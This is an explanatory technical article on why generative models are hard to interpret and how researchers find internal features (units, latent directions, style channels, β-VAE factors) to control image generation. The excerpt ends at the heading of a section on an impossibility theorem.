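# Why generative models are hard to interpret, and how finding their internal features helps control what they generate

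## What generative models are, why they are opaque, and what control requires

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data, such as images, text or sound, resembling the examples on which its developers trained it. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs look right. Because people don't set the weights by hand, they don't know beforehand which part of the network will deal with the colour of a sky or the tense of a verb. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. If they can locate the internal quantity that represents a property, they may also be able to increase or decrease it to control what the model generates. Where they can look depends on the kind of model,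 and four families matter here.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, and turns it into an image in a single pass. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates which are which. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce its errors and the generator's weights to increase them. After training, only the generator is needed. Nearby latent vectors usually give similar images, so it is natural to ask how the image changes along a straight line through the space of latent vectors.

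A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that vector. More exactly, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent number, and the decoder receives a vector drawn at random using those values. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on latent vectors that stray from a standard bell curve. A VAE generates by decoding a random vector drawn from that bell curve, and the output is usually plausible because of the penalty.

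To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images, in amounts from slight to total, and the network learns to estimate the added noise. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes part of it at each denoising step, using anywhere from a handful of steps to fifty or more. In a text-to-image system, the network also receives an encoded description at every step. The denoising network may be a U-Net, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, or a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

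An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far, so that the probability of a whole text is a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The finished text does not come from a single latent vector, so researchers who want to intervene have to change what the network computes during generation.

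### Units, directions and features

For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation. A single coordinate of that list is a unit, which may be a neuron or one channel of an image network. A direction is a vector in the space of activations (or of latent vectors) along which one can shift the list.

An invented portrait generator with a layer of just two units shows how these fit together. Suppose the network stores glasses along the direction (1, 0) and age along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that later layers draw each property according to its strength. A portrait with glasses at strength 2 and age at strength 5 then has the activation

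2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4).

The left-hand unit's value of 5 is a mixture, with 2 from the glasses and 3 from the age. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The right-hand unit's value of 4 comes from age alone, so it measures age perfectly, but adjusting only this unit also changes the glasses. Raising it to 4.8 while leaving the other unit at 5 gives the activation (5, 4.8), which corresponds to age 6 and glasses 1.4. The face gets older and the glasses fade. This is entanglement, where changing one property also changes another. Aging the face while keeping the glasses requires adding the whole age direction, which changes both units and gives (5.6, 4.8).

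The field has no settled definition of "feature." *Position* (2025), which argues for using interpretability tools to discover unknown concepts, defines a feature as a single dimension of a layer's output, and calls it interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) instead defines features as the fundamental units of representation, which cannot be split into simpler factors, but acknowledges that the notion is elusive. Most experiments use a looser definition, in which a feature is a property that the model represents internally, and researchers usually identify it with a unit or a direction. Under this definition, they still have to test whether a given feature is interpretable.

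### Why full access to the weights explains little

Developers can read every weight and record every activation of their own models. David Bau, who studies the internals of generative networks at Northeastern University, said in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. The difficulty is sifting through those signals. According to Bau, most questions about a network come down to what information it holds and what it uses that information for. Developers can't answer either question just by reading the weights.

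Even a small model trained on simple arithmetic can be hard to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that other researchers had trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though they could see every number in the network from the start.

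Generative models are hard to interpret partly because their training objective doesn't favour interpretable representations. It rewards a generator for producing a convincing face whether the model represents age in one unit or spreads it across four hundred. For some models, one can even rotate the latent space without worsening the fit to the data.

Sharkey and colleagues recount that early work looked for meaning in individual neurons but found that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse a unit to work with. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap.

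Correlations in the training data cause a different problem. If most people with glasses in a photo collection are older, a model can do well without learning to separate glasses from age. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and elephants by their hide rather than their shape. If such a network never separated fish from fingers, its "fish" direction represents both, and more careful algebra can't separate them.

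Generative models are also hard to interpret because they produce their output over many steps. A diffusion model applies its network repeatedly to an image that starts as mostly noise and ends nearly finished, so a unit may do different jobs at different steps. A language model uses each token it generates as input to the next prediction. According to Sharkey and colleagues, most research as of early 2025 still focused on the mechanisms behind a single prediction.

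The obstacle I would expect newcomers to underrate is the lack of an answer key.

Researchers have no list of true features to check a proposed one against, except in toy networks whose weights people have built by hand or compiled from a known program. They usually label a direction by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what those inputs share. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this often yields a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. In one study they cite, annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

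Some of a network's behaviour can still be explained. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow, well-defined behaviours, such as continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a text, which researchers have traced to a small set of causally relevant parts. These results fall far short of explaining a whole large model.

### How far control goes without features

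People already control generative models without knowing how they work internally. Users write prompts or supply conditioning inputs, which are further inputs that guide the output, such as a sketch, a reference photograph or a mask marking the region to change. Developers fine-tune models, training them further on examples of what they want, often by adding a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Anyone who proposes to control a model through its features has to explain what these methods lack.

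Users gain more control over image editing every year. OpenAI's *New ChatGPT Images is here* claimed that GPT Image 1.5, released in December 2025, changes only what the user asks for and preserves lighting, composition and people's appearance. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from September 2026, claimed further gains, including that earlier changes survive later ones. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) also reported much better likenesses of people and pets in early testing. Users can now sketch or point at the place to change. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reported that the next version also made the pointing tool available to developers.

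Independent tests suggest that the remaining failures mostly involve reasoning or world knowledge, which adjusting features for visual properties would not obviously fix. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks in which the system must work out for itself what the result should look like. Other AI models judged the edits, and an edit counted as correct only if it got full marks for following the instruction, preserving everything else and looking plausible. The best system, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, got 56.6% right overall, with 69% on tasks that required predicting the effect of an action and 27% on logical tasks such as puzzles and path-finding. Yang and colleagues observe that when the instruction spells out the change, editors often produce a plausible result that preserves the original's appearance, though they may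 still alter regions unrelated to the request. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) shows a similar split: open models match some commercial ones on basic edits but fall far behind on edits that need world knowledge.

So the case for features has to rest on narrower gains, and the one people mention most is control over the strength of an edit. An instruction such as "make her older" gives, in the words of *UniSlider* (2026), "one edit, not a family of them". But developers can train a usable strength slider without finding a feature. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) gives an editing model an extra input number that sets the strength of the edit. SliderEdit (2026) trains an adapter to cancel an edit and then scales the adapter between 0 and 1. That training fixes only the two ends of the range, so the picture can change abruptly in between. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026)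 adds training terms that push the model's prediction at each midpoint towards the average of its neighbours. When two AI judges compared adjacent slider positions, they found the stronger edit at the later position in 62% of comparisons for SliderEdit and 78% for SliderEdit++. Some of that gain comes from a different base model, since SliderEdit reached 72% when retrained on the same base as SliderEdit++.

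Another claimed benefit is local effect, or changing one property without changing others. A mask confines a change to a region, but it cannot separate two properties in the same region, such as a face's age and expression, whereas a direction might. Features might also give access to properties that are hard to put into words, such as a particular unevenness in film grain, and to ones that nobody thought to ask for, which is the use *Position* recommends.

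The last claimed gain is a control that one can inspect. When a prompt fails, the user can reword it and try again, with no view of what went wrong. A feature is a quantity that researchers can record, compare across inputs and switch off. I find this the most convincing of the four,

 though it argues for features as instruments of diagnosis more than as steering wheels. Sharkey and colleagues lean the same way: most of machine learning already works on changing what models do, they note, so interpretability's comparative advantage probably lies in auditing, debugging and monitoring. In language models, measured comparisons have so far tended to favour the plain prompt for steering.

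### Detection, causation and control

Claims about features often conflate detecting, causing and controlling a property, which each need separate evidence. A feature *detects* a property if its value is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. It *causes* the property if changing only the feature changes whether or how strongly the property appears in the output. It *controls* the property if adjusting the feature can change the property by the intended amount without side effects, meaning unintended changes to the output, including a loss of quality.

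A unit in a generative model can detect a feature well without controlling it. Suppose a landscape generator has a unit that is active in 98 of 100 snowy scenes and hardly ever in others. When researchers set the unit to zero while the model draws a snowy field, the snow stays. When they turn it up on a beach scene, the sky goes white but no snow falls. The unit computes the pale sky that accompanies snow in the training photographs, but it does not cause snow and so cannot control it. Suppose the researchers then find a direction that adds snow to a summer meadow but also strips the trees of their leaves. This direction causes snow, but it fails as a control for someone who wants snow on green leaves, though it may be just right for someone who wants a winter scene. A test of control therefore has to state in advance what should stay the same.

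The same gap exists in real models. Researchers often test whether a property can be detected by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output. Even when the activations do affect the output, the best direction for detecting a property may differ from the direction that produces it, as with the age unit in the two-unit portrait generator. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies this distinction to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Their encoder detects and their decoder generates, and the encoder's weights need not cleanly represent anything.

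Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the gap between what activates a feature and what amplifying it does in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on that list. The output score measures how far amplifying the feature raises the list's highest-ranked token after a neutral opening ("In my experience,"). Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

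One feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate amplification did not bring the concept into the text, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and the tokens it favoured were all forms of "hair". A label based on what activates the feature would have missed this connection. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher one it repeated "hair" over and over. The hair feature therefore had a causal effect on the output at both strengths, but gave control only at the lower one.

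Both scores would miss some features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can work by changing which earlier words the model attends to, without corresponding to any recognisable input or output token.

Interventions can also mislead. Ablation (removing a unit's or feature's contribution) may change nothing because a backup component takes over, so a null result does not prove that the ablated component was idle. Pushing a component too hard can produce an out-of-distribution activation, one unlike any the network computes without intervention, and the result may reveal little about normal operation. An intervention can also lack side effects simply because it has no effect at all. When Zarei and colleagues scored sliders for smoothness, a slider with no visible effect would have received a perfect score, so they weighted each score by how strongly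 the final image showed the requested edit.

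## GANs: units that draw objects and directions that change attributes

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found several kinds of control inside GANs. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) described GANs as dominating generative modelling at the time. Diffusion models have since replaced them for general image generation, and some companies also use autoregressive models, which build a picture token by token. GANs are easier to analyse because each layer has a single activation per image. Researchers who later looked for similar directions in the denoising networks of diffusion models had to handle a new activation at every step.

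Some of the GAN work concerned units in the middle of the generator, and some concerned directions in the latent space that feeds it.

### Units that match objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a generator that draws dining rooms has an internal variable for the table. They studied Progressive GANs, which start training on tiny images and gain layers until they reach full resolution. Each generator was trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. A unit in these networks is a channel. Its activation is a small grid of numbers, each corresponding to a region of the picture, so the grid shows where the unit is active and how strongly.

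To test whether a unit detects tables, Bau and colleagues enlarged its grid to the size of the image and marked every place where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to an object class, marked the tables. The overlap score, usually called intersection over union (IoU), compares the two areas:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z)\cap S_c(z)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z)\cup S_c(z)|}$$

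Here $M_u(z)$ is the area marked for unit $u$ in the image made from latent vector $z$, $S_c(z)$ is the area that belongs to object class $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is an average over random latent vectors. Suppose the area marked for a unit covers 300 pixels, the table covers 400, and they overlap in 180. Together they cover 520 pixels, so the score is 180/520, or about 0.35. A perfect match scores 1. The threshold for each unit-class pair is the level at which the marked area carries the most information about the object, measured on a separate set of images.

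One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34. That is well short of 1, but the grid is coarser than the image, so even a unit that tracked tables faithfully would miss their outlines. Bau and colleagues were impressed by the variety of the tables, which differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter and had nothing obvious in common except being tables. Of the 512 units in that layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 units in a living-room generator matched sofas. The threshold for a match could be low. In their comparison of scene types, an overlap above 0.05 was enough if the unit also classified more than 75% of pixels correctly.

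Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgment. They showed crowdworkers the images that most activated each of 512 units in the living-room generator and asked for a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the workers' labels were the same word. Workers did not agree on a description for the other 311. The segmentation method gave a confident label to 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels as accurate.

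Human labels sometimes disagreed with those based on the overlap score. People labelled one unit "sofa" after looking at its 20 most activating images, but over 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings. People correctly identified another unit that responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The method could not, because an overlap score can only find concepts that the segmentation network has a class for, and it had none for these bars. The segmentation network also made mistakes on distorted images from an older GAN, finding "sky" and "ground" in bedrooms.

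In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, what the units matched depended on their depth. The first layer's units matched almost no objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Bau and colleagues describe this layer as entangled. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts of objects, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours. The middle layers are therefore the place to look for units that control whether a sofa appears, because by then the generator has turned the latent vector into a layout but has not yet added texture.

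### Forcing units on and off

To test for causation as well as detection, Bau and colleagues intervened in two ways. They ablated a set of units by setting their activations to zero, and they inserted the set by raising its activations to a fixed value, namely their typical level in places where the object appears. The average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on an object class $c$ is the difference between the two results:

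$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[S_c(x_{\text{inserted}})]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[S_c(x_{\text{ablated}})]$$

The average runs over latent vectors $z$ and places $P$ in the image. If trees appear at 30% of the tested places after insertion and at 5% after ablation, the difference is 0.25. Bau and colleagues then divide by how common the object normally is, so they can compare rare objects with frequent ones.

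Objects usually depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues next had to choose which units to change together. Because there are too many groups of 20 among 512 units to test them all, they gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that determined how far to ablate or insert it. An optimiser, starting from the overlap scores, adjusted all the weights to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that kept their total small. The 20 units with the largest weights formed the final set, which they used for every image. As they ablated more of the tree units in a church generator, more trees disappeared while the buildings stayed.

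In conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the pixels belonging to people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs got smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Removal also depended on the type of scene. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables were from conference rooms, and sometimes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photograph of that type of scene contains it, as with chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the photographs. Chairs might also remain because other units draw them too.

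The most practical experiment dealt with flaws in generated images. A person looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer and, in about ten minutes, flagged 20 units whose images had visible artefacts. Bau and colleagues then ablated these units and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are better.

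| Intervention | FID | Share of judgements preferring the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random control rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would help. But the test images all strongly activated the artefact units, so the drop in FID measures how well the ablation repairs bad images. The gain over all of the generator's output would be smaller. An automatic method flagged the 20 units whose top-activating images had the worst FID, and 10 of these were also among the units chosen by people.

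Insertion depended heavily on context. Bau and colleagues inserted 20 door units at a single point in church scenes, with the same values every time. On a building, this produced a door whose size, orientation and material suited the building. Windows and brickwork were good places for a new door, and an existing door sometimes grew larger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. When Bau and colleagues traced the effect through the later layers, they found that the same small change in activations made a larger difference near buildings than near trees or sky, but they could not explain how the later layers suppress the door. The units cause doors only together with the surrounding activations, so a user could not add a door to the sky this way.

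### Principal directions in GANSpace

Finding object units requires a segmentation network and a list of classes. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) needs neither. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Härkönen and colleagues expected the directions of greatest variation inside a generator to correspond to important changes in the picture.

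PCA is useless on the original latent vectors, because these come from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for realistic faces, offers a better place. It passes the latent vector $z$ through a small network that outputs a second vector, $w$, and it is $w$ that feeds the layers that draw the image. Härkönen and colleagues sampled a million random vectors $z$, computed $w$ for each, and ran PCA on the results, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the principal directions, an edit is

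$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each entry of $x$ is a slider. All sliders start at zero. Setting the third to 2 and leaving the rest alone moves $w$ two steps along the third principal direction.

BigGAN, which draws a thousand classes of object, has no such intermediate vector, so the procedure takes a detour:

1. Sample many latent vectors $z_j$ and record the activation $y_j$ that each produces at an early layer. Härkönen and colleagues used the first linear layer.
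2. Run PCA on these activations to get the directions $V$ and the mean activation $\mu$.
3. Compute each activation's position along the directions, $x_j = V^T(y_j-\mu)$.
4. With a fresh set of samples, find by least squares the latent directions $U$ that best predict $z_j$ from $x_j$, that is, minimise $\sum_j \lVert Ux_j - z_j\rVert^2$.
5. Edit the latent vector itself: $z' = z + Ux$.

In every model that Härkönen and colleagues tried, large changes of viewpoint and shape were confined to roughly the first 20 PCA directions. When they fixed the first eight PCA coordinates of a generated cat and randomised the other 504, they got different-looking cats in about the same pose. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the cat kept its appearance while its pose and the camera angle changed. Using eight random directions instead did not separate appearance from pose and camera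 angle in this way.

But a principal direction can change more than one property. One of the strongest in the face model turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues found that they could often reduce such side effects by applying a direction only at some layers. StyleGAN normally sends the same $w$ to every layer, but a user can send the edited vector to layers 0 to 2 and the original to the rest. With that restriction, the direction turned the head with little other change. Another direction changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but applying it only from layer 5 onwards changed mainly the lighting.

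This works because different layers control different attributes. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied face edits to a few layers at a time and scored the results with attribute classifiers. A pose edit changed the pose score by 0.51 when applied to all 18 layers and by 0.42 when applied to only the first two. A gender edit changed the gender score by 0.45 when applied to all layers but by only 0.05 when applied to the first two, because nearly all of its effect came from the next two. If a direction changes both pose and gender, applying it to only the first two layers therefore keeps most of the pose change and removes most of the gender change. This method cannot separate two attributes that the same layers control.

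GANSpace still needs a person to browse the sliders, try ranges of layers and name whatever looks useful. The published examples are the ones that looked clean, and Härkönen and colleagues compared them with earlier methods by eye, without scoring side effects. GANSpace's directions matched supervised ones surprisingly well, with slightly more entanglement. The first ten or so sliders worked up to about two standard deviations from the centre before the image became unrealistic, while a slider for face roundness could go to 20.

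Restricting edits to certain layers still left some attributes entangled. Making a car more "sporty" also put it on an open road, while making it more family-friendly put it in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues attribute this to the usual backgrounds in car advertising. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, and moving a gender slider to the male end tended to add a microphone.

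Other combinations never appeared. A wrinkle slider aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and sliders for makeup and lipstick did little or nothing to male faces. Sliders for masculinity and age combined freely, except that they did not produce a masculine little boy. Gaps in the training photographs may explain both the sliders that do nothing and those that do too much.

### Supervised directions, learned directions and single channels

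A user who already knows which attribute to change can search for it directly. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces and scored each with a classifier for attributes such as age or glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their latent vectors. This classifier defines a flat boundary in latent space, with, for example, faces with glasses on one side and faces without on the other. The edit moves the latent vector at right angles to the boundary: $z' = z + \alpha n$, where $n$ is the perpendicular direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In a Progressive GAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of held-out clear cases, and between 75% (age) and 90% (pose)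 of all other faces. Small edits worked well, but beyond a distance of about 5 from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random latent vectors lie that far out, so a long edit gives the generator inputs it practically never received in training. The method's main limit is that it finds only attributes for which someone has a classifier.

Voynov and Babenko trained their directions instead of computing them, without using attribute labels. Their method picks one of $K$ candidate directions at random and shifts a latent vector along it. A second network, the reconstructor, compares the images from before and after the shift and predicts which direction was used and how large the shift was. Training adjusts both the reconstructor and the directions to make these predictions more accurate, so the directions come to produce changes that are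 easy to tell apart. In BigGAN, one direction erased the background and left the object on white, which nobody had thought to look for. Eleven assessors then judged whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily described property. On handwritten digits, 47% of judgements were favourable, against 6% for random directions. The gain on larger models was much less clear. For a face generator the figures were 30% and 29%, and for BigGAN the learned directions scored 69% while its plain latent coordinates scored 66%. The learned directions were easier to tell apart in every case, but that does not make them interpretable, because the reconstructor could easily identify a direction that always adds glasses and wrinkles together.

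*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) returned to individual units, this time the style values in StyleGAN2. Each layer converts $w$ into style values, one per channel, which scale the channels as the layer draws. A face generator has 9,088 of these values, and changing a single one often gave a clean edit. To find the value for an attribute, Wu and colleagues took 10 to 30 example images and looked for channels whose values were far from the average and similar across the examples. They used 1,000 examples per attribute to establish which channels were correct. Of 26 facial attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled them cleanly, as judged by eye. They then compared these channels with GANSpace and the classifier-based directions on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They adjusted each edit until the output of the target attribute's classifier changed by the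 same amount, and measured how much the outputs of the classifiers for all other attributes changed. The single channels had the smallest side effects for all three attributes at every strength. However, three attributes is a small sample, and all three were among those with a clean channel.

All of these edits start with an image that the generator made itself. To edit a photograph, one must first find internal values that reproduce it. Wu and colleagues got the most accurate copies by optimising all the style values directly, but edits to those copies produced the worst artefacts, probably because thousands of free values can reproduce a photograph in combinations that the generator never produces on its own. Optimising $w$ gave less accurate copies that could be edited more naturally. A workable compromise was to train an encoder to supply a starting point and then optimise for only 50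 steps.

### Data, model or method

Editing a generated face to look older can also add glasses. The cause may be the training photographs, what the generator learned from them, or the direction the researchers chose. Evidence from 2018 to 2020 points to each of these causes in different cases.

It is easy to argue that the correlations between attributes come from the training data. Shen and colleagues measured how strongly attributes correlate in the celebrity photographs used to train a Progressive GAN and in the faces it generated, and the two sets of correlations were very close. Age, gender and glasses were correlated in both, while pose and smiling were nearly independent of everything else. The directions they found followed the same pattern, with those for correlated attributes pointing partly the same way.

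However, correlated training data don't necessarily produce entangled controls. Grey hair goes with age in the training photographs, and when Wu and colleagues turned hair grey with a GANSpace direction, the rest of the face aged too. The classifier-based direction added wrinkles. A single style channel changed the hair and appeared to leave the face unchanged. The generator had evidently learned to draw grey hair separately from old skin, so for this attribute the entanglement came from the methods used to find the directions.

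The methods bundle such properties because of how they find directions. A classifier trained to separate 10,000 grey-haired people from 10,000 others will use any property that differs between the groups, including wrinkles. PCA finds directions of large variation, so two properties that vary together contribute to the same direction.

Some bundling can be undone with algebra. If $n_1$ is the direction for age and $n_2$ the one for gender, Shen and colleagues subtract from the age direction the part that it shares with gender:

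$$n_1' = n_1-(n_1^Tn_2)\,n_2$$

Moving along $n_1'$ leaves the vector's position along $n_2$ unchanged, because $n_2^Tn_1' = n_1^Tn_2-n_1^Tn_2 = 0$. In the Progressive GAN, the original age direction tended to turn women into men as it aged them, and the corrected direction largely avoided this. In one example, correcting for several attributes at once made the person's hair blend into the background.

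The same repair didn't work in StyleGAN's intermediate space, the space of vectors $w$. The directions there were already almost at right angles, so subtracting the shared part changed almost nothing, yet ageing a face still gave it glasses. Right angles guarantee independent attributes only if the attribute scores depend linearly on the vector and the vectors follow a normal distribution. The original latent vectors are drawn from a normal distribution, but the vectors $w$ don't follow one. Shen and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the failure, and that a flat boundary may also be too crude for the intermediate space.

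The model and the place where one intervenes in it also matter. Wu and colleagues scored three spaces of one StyleGAN2 face generator on the same images, with a best possible score of 1. The "disentanglement" score is high if each coordinate captures at most one attribute, and the "completeness" score is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
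|---|---|---|
| Original latent vector $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate vector $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 |

All three rows use the same photographs and weights, so neither can explain the differences. However, these scores measure only single coordinates, so they would not capture a clean property that lies along a diagonal direction in $w$. The door experiment shows a limit in the model itself more clearly, because the inserted activations were identical everywhere, but the later layers produced a door on a wall and nothing in the sky.

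It is hard to tell why Wu and colleagues found no clean channel for ten of the attributes. They point to correlations in the data between big lips and skin colour, and between high cheekbones and smiling. But smiling raises the cheeks, so no collection of photographs could fully separate the last two. The generator had separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, and "young" is partly a name for a combination of such things, so a single channel for it would be surprising. For arched and bushy eyebrows, the method missed clean channels that Wu and colleagues later found by searching for channels that affect a particular region of the face.

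The classifiers used to measure entanglement are themselves entangled. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, and a grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman, because such faces were rare in the training data. They therefore measured changes in a classifier's raw score instead of its yes-or-no output. This helps, but an edit that makes a face more feminine may still raise the lipstick score without adding lipstick. The classifiers may therefore account for some of the entanglement in published comparisons and also hide some that is real.

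A cleaner test would be to train the same generator design twice, once on ordinary photographs and once on a set in which, for example, young people wear glasses as often as old people do. Researchers would then apply the same search to both generators. Shen and colleagues came closest to this when they compared generators trained on two collections of faces, but those generators also differed in design. Even perfectly balanced photographs would not fully determine which factors a generator separates, since theorists have proved that data alone cannot do so.

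## Variational autoencoders trained to separate factors, and the impossibility theorem

The GAN studies looked for controls in generators that had not been trained to separate factors such as age and glasses. Another approach is to train the model to separate them, so that each latent coordinate controls one factor, like a slider. Most work on this approach uses VAEs, whose encoder can also provide the coordinates for an existing photograph.

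In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) call a representation disentangled if each latent coordinate responds to changes in a single generative factor and is relatively insensitive to the others. Generative factors are the underlying variables that produce an image, such as an object's size, position or colour. Coordinates can be statistically independent without meeting this definition. Higgins and colleagues point out that PCA yields independent coordinates that generally don't line up with the factors.

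### The β-VAE objective

β-VAE keeps the ordinary VAE's reconstruction error and multiplies its penalty on straying latent vectors by a number β. Written as a quantity to maximise, the objective for an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$q(z\mid x)$ is the bell curve that the encoder outputs for the image. The left-hand term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, given latent vectors drawn from that curve, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curve is from $p(z)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in every coordinate. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

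For one coordinate with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A coordinate that outputs mean 0 and spread 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information. One that outputs mean 2 and spread 0.1 specifies a value precisely and has a divergence of 3.8. At β = 4, this adds a penalty of 15.2 to the loss, and encoding a factor that alters only a few pixels may no longer reduce the reconstruction error by enough to offset the penalty.

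Averaged over the dataset, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

$I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between the image and the latent vector, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset. Raising β therefore limits how much information about the image the latent vector can hold, and also pushes the coordinates towards independence. Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, encourage independence without further limiting that information, by adding a penalty only on dependence between coordinates.

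A high β usually makes reconstructions blurry and loses minor factors. Higgins and colleagues also found that disentanglement peaks at an intermediate β. When β is too low, the factors stay entangled, and when it is too high, the latent vector has too little capacity for all the factors, so the model combines several in one coordinate. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, a 2018 follow-up, proposes relaxing the capacity limit during training to improve reconstructions.

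On celebrity photographs, changing the ordinary VAE's coordinate for head rotation also changed the person's expression and gender, while a β-VAE with β = 250 separated these factors. A β-VAE trained on chairs generated an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that appeared in no training image. To measure separation, Higgins and colleagues made 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, covering every combination of shape, position, size and rotation. They took pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and averaged the absolute differences between their latent vectors. From these averages, a linear classifier predicted which factor the pairs shared with 99.2% accuracy for a β-VAE with β = 4, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary VAE and 84.9% for PCA.

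This dataset suits the method unusually well because every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, which makes the factors independent. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that the coordinates are not guaranteed to align with the factors people find intuitive, though they found such alignment very common.

### Two generators that no dataset can tell apart

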